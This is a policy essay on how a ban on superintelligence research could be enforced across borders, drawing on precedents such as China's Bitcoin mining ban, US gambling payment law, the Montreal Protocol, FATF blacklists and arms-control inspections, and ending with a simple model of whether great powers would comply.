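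*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that China still had 12.2% of world hashrate in mid-2026, five years after the ban. That is about 115 EH/s, nearly three times the roughly 40 EH/s it had in January 2022, although newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. Philpot works for a mining services company, and all these figures are estimates. The Cambridge data published in July 2021 came from mining groups with only about 37% of the network's computing power.

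China's ban succeeded in ending open mining there, but it reduced mining worldwide for only about six months. An AI ban might do better for two reasons. First, China made no serious effort to keep the machines from leaving, whereas the United States could treat departing AI chips as illegal exports. Second, Bitcoin replaces lost miners almost automatically, because the network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines are running. When 38% of the hashrate disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 60% more once the puzzle's difficulty had adjusted. Foreign AI companies would also gain customers if American ones had to stop, but less directly.

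Bitcoin miners have to run their machines all day for the work to be worth anything, but an AI researcher can test a training method in four days on eight rented chips and then switch them off. If a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining could continue in a country with extensive surveillance and a strict ban, small AI experiments would probably be even easier to hide.

### Blocking payments to offshore gambling sites

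A company that moved abroad would probably still want customers at home, and the United States has some experience of blocking payments from such customers. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, adopted in October 2006, stops payments to illegal gambling businesses without outlawing all online gambling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Gambling* explains. Most online gambling sites were based abroad, but they drew as much as 60% of their revenue from Americans, according to Network Computing's *Online Gambling Gone Wild*.

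Publicly listed companies left the American market at once. Before the president had signed the law, PartyGaming, which owned the largest poker site, announced that it would stop taking American players, and the other listed companies followed, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S*. PartyGaming had made about 75% of its revenue in the United States. It cut 945 jobs, around 41% of its staff, according to Card Player's *PartyGaming's Financial Recovery Still Going Slow*. It survived by finding customers in other countries, and within two years its revenue and profits were growing again, according to The Independent's *Casino users boost Partygaming profits*.

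Some privately owned companies stayed and took over the business. One of them, PokerStars, became the largest poker site in the world, according to InterGame's *Consolation in consolidation*.

In surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of men aged 18 to 22 who gambled online at least once a week fell from 6% in 2006 to 2% in 2007, according to Adweek. The survey's director, Dan Romer, said in *Card Playing Down Among College-Age Youth; Internet Gambling Also Declines* (2007) that the law seemed to have had its intended effect. But the share who played cards for money every week, online or offline, fell from 16.3% to 4.4% over the same period. Most of that drop must have happened offline, where the law didn't apply, so poker going out of fashion probably explains part of the online decline too.

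The effect didn't last. The share of these men who gambled online at least once a month rose from 4.4% in 2008 to 16% in 2010, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Internet Gambling Grows Among Male Youth Ages 18 to 22*, although weekly use stayed at about 3%. By then Romer had concluded that payment restrictions were "no longer a barrier to young people", quoted in Social Science Space's *Increase in Internet Gambling Among Male Youth* (2011).

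In April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars and two rivals, accusing them of tricking banks by disguising gambling payments as purchases from fake shops selling things like jewellery and golf balls. They also seized the companies' web addresses. PokerStars stopped serving Americans and later agreed to pay $731 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The payment law took four and a half years and a criminal case to remove the companies most determined to ignore it.

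An AI company could disguise payments more easily than a gambling site can. Card networks give gambling sites their own merchant code, which a bank can block, but a subscription to a forbidden AI system looks much like any other software subscription. Blocking payments would still hurt a large company that wanted to stay respectable, as it hurt PartyGaming. It would not affect a laboratory that had no customers and relied on foreign investment.

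### Who would stay and who would leave

The table assumes that only the United States has a ban, that it also controls exports of chips and weights, and that the president enforces both.

| Organisation | Could it leave? | What would probably go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Not as a whole | Some staff and what they remember, perhaps a copied model |
| Venture-funded laboratory | With difficulty, since its money and chips are easy to freeze | The founders and much of the team, if foreign investors want them |
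| University laboratory | Easily | Researchers who find posts at foreign universities |
| Volunteer group | Most members are already abroad | Almost everything |

The organisations with the most computing power are therefore the easiest to keep in the country. Those that do the small experiments that hardware control misses are the hardest to keep, and they would lose little by moving. A university group that tests training methods on eight H100s could rent the same chips in another country for about $24 an hour. A few dozen former employees of a big company could do much more. With rich foreign backers, they could easily pay the roughly $21 million it costs to rent chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, though the largest runs use far more computing power. To prevent such work abroad, the United States would have to control what chips in other countries are used for as well as where chips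 are sold.

How much this would weaken the ban depends on how many researchers moved. Suppose 60% of the world's relevant researchers work in the United States. If they all stopped, world effort would fall to 40% of its current level. If a fifth of them carried on abroad, it would fall only to 52%. By the earlier formula, a year of progress at today's pace would then take 1.9 years instead of 2.5 if every researcher contributes equally, or 1.4 years instead of 1.6 if each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

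Both the 60% and the fifth are guesses, and the researchers who leave might be unusually good. But in this example they limit the slowdown less than the 40% who were never under the ban.

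## How could other countries be brought under the ban?

A ban in the United States alone would leave laboratories in China, France and elsewhere free to continue their research, even if no American researcher moved abroad to join them. How long the ban delayed AI development would depend on how far behind these laboratories are and how quickly they could advance without American rivals.

### How much delay could one country buy?

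Epoch AI compares models by combining their scores on many tests. In January 2026 it calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues had guessed six months in 2025. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two averages are hard to reconcile, and both are rough. They also cover only released models, so an American company with a much better private model would have a larger lead than these averages show.

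Open weights shorten the delay because a foreign group can start from a finished model and train it further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones.

A ban that stopped only American companies would delay AI by more than the Chinese lag if Chinese laboratories advanced more slowly than American ones. Suppose American companies would have built a certain system in two years without a ban. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind would need 31 months at the American pace, so the ban would delay the system by seven months. At half that pace, the laboratory would need 62 months, and the delay would be more than three years.

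If the United States imposed a ban alone, Chinese laboratories might well slow down, because they learn from American papers and products and would have fewer competitors to chase. They might also speed up if they hired researchers who lost their jobs because of the ban. Nobody has good data on which effect would be larger, so the evidence doesn't establish that a unilateral ban would delay AI by only a few months. But a government that needed a long delay couldn't count on a unilateral ban to provide it. Scher and colleagues expect that even a joint American and Chinese ban would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

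Governments could gain more time by prosecuting their own people for banned research done abroad, restricting trade with countries that stay out of the ban, blacklisting those countries, or agreeing a treaty.

### Prosecuting people for work abroad

An extraterritorial offence would let American prosecutors charge an American engineer who did restricted research in Toronto, or an American company that paid for it. The best-known model is the law against bribing foreign officials, which Congress passed in 1977 after more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. It covers American citizens and companies anywhere in the world, as well as foreign companies that sell shares on American exchanges. Siemens, a German engineering company listed in New York, paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 over bribery in several countries.

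For twenty years the United States was almost alone in banning foreign bribery. American companies complained that their foreign rivals could still bribe officials and, in countries such as Germany, even deduct the bribes from their taxes. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an international agreement, and in 1997 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention against foreign bribery. Each of its 46 current parties has to make foreign bribery a crime and let the others review how well it enforces the law.

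Enforcement has been patchy. Transparency International, a campaign group, judged in 2022 that only the United States and Switzerland were enforcing the convention actively. China and India never joined. In February 2025 President Trump paused American enforcement for several months because he thought the law put American companies at a disadvantage, as those companies had complained in the 1980s.

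An AI ban could spread the same way, with companies bound by it at home lobbying for other countries to adopt it, but twenty years would be much too slow. The offence would also mainly deter people who wanted to return home or had property there. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, so an American in a country without a ban would be fairly safe from extradition until they travelled.

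Neither of the current bills clearly makes it an offence to do banned research abroad. Under ControlAI's draft for the British Parliament, nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the UK. A British researcher could therefore move to Toronto and continue the research there. A manager in London who ran the Toronto laboratory might still be liable, because the draft covers work if a substantial part of its "organisational steps" takes place in Britain. The American sponsors' summary of their bill doesn't mention conduct abroad. American judges presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the bill would need to cover conduct abroad explicitly.

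### Restricting trade

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, used trade restrictions to bring countries in. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and stop selling CFCs to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of fridges and other products containing CFCs. A country that met the treaty's targets could avoid these limits without joining.

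By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has since phased out almost all CFC production. Trade limits were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the switch.

Scientists could also check compliance with the CFC ban by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A ban on AI research could not be monitored this way, because a new training method leaves no trace in the air.

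The Protocol's members also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical. An AI service trained with a forbidden method is similar, because a customs officer, or even an expert user, often couldn't tell how its developers had made it.

Chips are a better target. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Sales of other chips to those countries would also need authorisation if the chips were made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which dates from about 2011. That covers the processors in today's phones and many of the chips in cars. Countries outside the treaty could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, although Scher and colleagues suggest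 that members could end this as well.

Few countries could put up with losing their supply of phone chips for long. The measure would also hurt people in places that have never done any AI research, so members would probably have to grant many exceptions. It would put less pressure on China, which has its own chip industry. This is one reason the draft makes China a founding member.

Sanders has proposed a milder version. His March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt the construction of data centres and also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers. The export restriction would put pressure on other countries to pass such laws, though a government could pass one and then ignore it.

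### Blacklisting countries

A list of uncooperative countries can work without a treaty. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. It publishes standards, sends experts from other countries to check whether each government meets them, and names those that don't on one of two lists. The first covers countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under supervision. The second covers the worst cases, including Iran and North Korea, and FATF asks all governments to protect their banks from dealings with those countries.

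FATF can't fine anyone, so the pressure comes from banks and investors, which treat a listed country as risky. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder list reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

Governments respond to being listed by FATF. It named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, including Russia and Israel, and had removed all of them by 2006 after they changed their laws or practices. The United Arab Emirates was on the milder list for about two years, until 2024. But the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities were seizing less than 1% of criminal money. Countries can change their laws to get off a list without catching many more criminals.

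An AI list would name countries that allowed restricted research or failed to prosecute it. Banks would check customers in those countries more closely, and cloud companies and chip suppliers could do the same. This should work well on a financial centre like Dubai or Singapore, which would lose far more from being listed than it could gain from hosting one laboratory that had moved to avoid the ban.

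A blacklist would work much less well on a great power. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. China is a member of FATF, and an AI blacklist that needed China's agreement would be unlikely to include China.

### A treaty with inspectors

The draft treaty would oblige each member to outlaw the prohibited research and to prevent it in practice, whoever was doing it. On a plain reading, a government would break the treaty if a private laboratory did the research on its territory, even if officials knew nothing about it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker in this respect. Its first article forbids nuclear-armed members to help others get the bomb but doesn't oblige them to stop everyone else from building one.

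Each member country would set up an agency to penalise violators and to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. A Chinese physicist who was unsure whether a project was legal could ask China's agency, which could pass the question to the treaty's technical body. That body would decide which research to restrict, under the supervision of an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

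The veto is a serious weakness because an inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every council member. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. If the council did agree, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for the veto, but if one side blocked an inspection, the other would have no way to settle its suspicion.

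The United States and the Soviet Union accepted stronger inspections in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For the first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites, and the other side could not veto them. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. A similar inspection quota would improve the AI treaty if it also covered undeclared sites.

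Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has agreed to follow its principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. It could do the same for chip factories.

A member could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, or let inspectors disable them. A government leaving to build superintelligence would refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions haven't persuaded it to give up its weapons.

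### Sabotage and air strikes

If trade limits, sanctions and visa bans failed, the draft would allow members to use force. They could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. These measures could apply to a member, a country that had left or one that had never joined.

Under the draft, a member could use force only if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it couldn't occupy territory or try to change the government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack only after it happened.

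Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty set limits on it. They cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

There is a strong legal objection to attacking a country because of what it might build. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers think this wording rules out such an attack. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

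That attack may also have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi programme, concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to start a larger and more secret effort to build nuclear weapons. A country whose data centre had been bombed could similarly rebuild underground.

The evidence for an attack could also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a research project is harder to identify than a weapons factory. Bombing a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, so force is a credible threat only against weaker states.

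Air strikes also do little to enforce restrictions on organisations. A strike can destroy a cluster of 10,000 chips, but it could not be justified against a few researchers with eight chips in a university building. The treaty would depend on the host government to enforce it against such small projects.

### What the two bills would require

The American bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. As Sanders and Casar summarise it, this clause sets no deadline and names no treaty, so a president who disliked the idea could probably comply by holding a few meetings.

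ControlAI's draft is much more specific. The Home Secretary would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The government would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually on its progress. The first report would set out its negotiating aims. These duties would make it harder for ministers to drop the subject, though they couldn't make other governments agree. Giving the job to the Home Secretary is also slightly odd, since the Foreign Office usually negotiates treaties.

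The draft would also require the government to have a plan, within six months of the law passing, for what to do if someone abroad seemed likely to build superintelligence. The plan would cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and the government would have to test it at least every six months. The draft doesn't say whether the response could include force.

### Talks between the United States and China

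President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House uses "super intelligence" as broadly as the Treasury's proposed investment rules do.

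US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents planned for that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. He also said there should be "no illusions" about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

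Nothing on Bessent's list would stop either country from doing any research, but the talks could still help prepare for a treaty. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between the two governments among the steps countries could take now, and they expect an agreement to grow from small confidence-building measures. Shared testing methods would also help inspectors later, since both sides would already agree on how to measure what a model can do.

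### Would a great power comply?

Critics of a treaty say that no great power will give up a military advantage or trust a rival's promise that it can't check. Supporters answer that a shared fear of losing control of AI would give each side a reason to comply, even if it distrusted the other.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how dangerous the leaders think superintelligence is. Let *p* be the chance that building it destroys everyone, *V* the value to a country of building it first and surviving, and *L* the loss if it goes wrong. If a country is sure that its rival is complying, cheating is worthwhile only if:

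(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

Suppose *L* is ten times *V*. Cheating then pays if *p* is below about 9%.

The country also has to consider that its rival might be cheating. We assume that a win for the rival would be as bad for the country as its own win would be good, that two countries in a race are equally likely to win, and that racing raises *p* by five percentage points because both take less care.

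| Leaders' estimate of *p* | Would they cheat if sure the rival was complying? | They comply if the chance that the rival is cheating is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | They never comply |
| 10% | No | 20% |
| 20% | No | 80% |

Leaders who put the risk at 5% do not comply, as the critics expect, and inspections would not change their minds without the threat of punishment. Leaders who put it at 20% comply even if they strongly suspect that their rival is cheating. Inspections matter most between these two levels. At 10%, leaders comply only if they are at least 80% confident that the other side is complying too.

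The numbers are invented, and supporters would say that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as winning is good. If it is 100 times as bad, the 9% falls to about 1%. But leaders may not reason this way. Governments have often accepted small risks of enormous disasters, as they did by keeping thousands of nuclear weapons on alert.

In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But whether a country joins the ban depends on what its political and military leaders believe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest he still isn't.

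Past arms treaties don't settle the dispute either. Under the missile treaty, rivals gave up weapons they already had, and inspectors could count them. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. Large training runs are more like the missiles, while small experiments are more like the biological weapons.

Even an honest government could find it difficult to prove that it was complying. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, which damages trust even if they have nothing to hide. Some governments might also stockpile chips before a ban began. As a last resort, a country could switch off its AI chips and let its rivals check that they stayed off. It would then lose the use of existing AI services, and the checks would not cover any chips it had hidden.

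To win the argument, critics would need to show that at least one of the two governments would still treat the risk as small after its own scientists had warned it, or that a secret project could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed. The second claim depends on how fast a secret project could move. A project that stayed hidden for 14 years, as the Soviet one did, and moved at a tenth of today's pace would make as much progress as researchers now make in about 17 months. That is more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models, so it could matter a good deal, but the other side would have 14 years to discover the project.

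Supporters would need to show that both governments are afraid enough of losing control of AI to act, and that inspectors could find a secret project in time. Speeches about shared risks are weak evidence of that fear because a government can make them without giving anything up. A government would provide much stronger evidence by stopping a leading project of its own or letting the other's inspectors into a military data centre.
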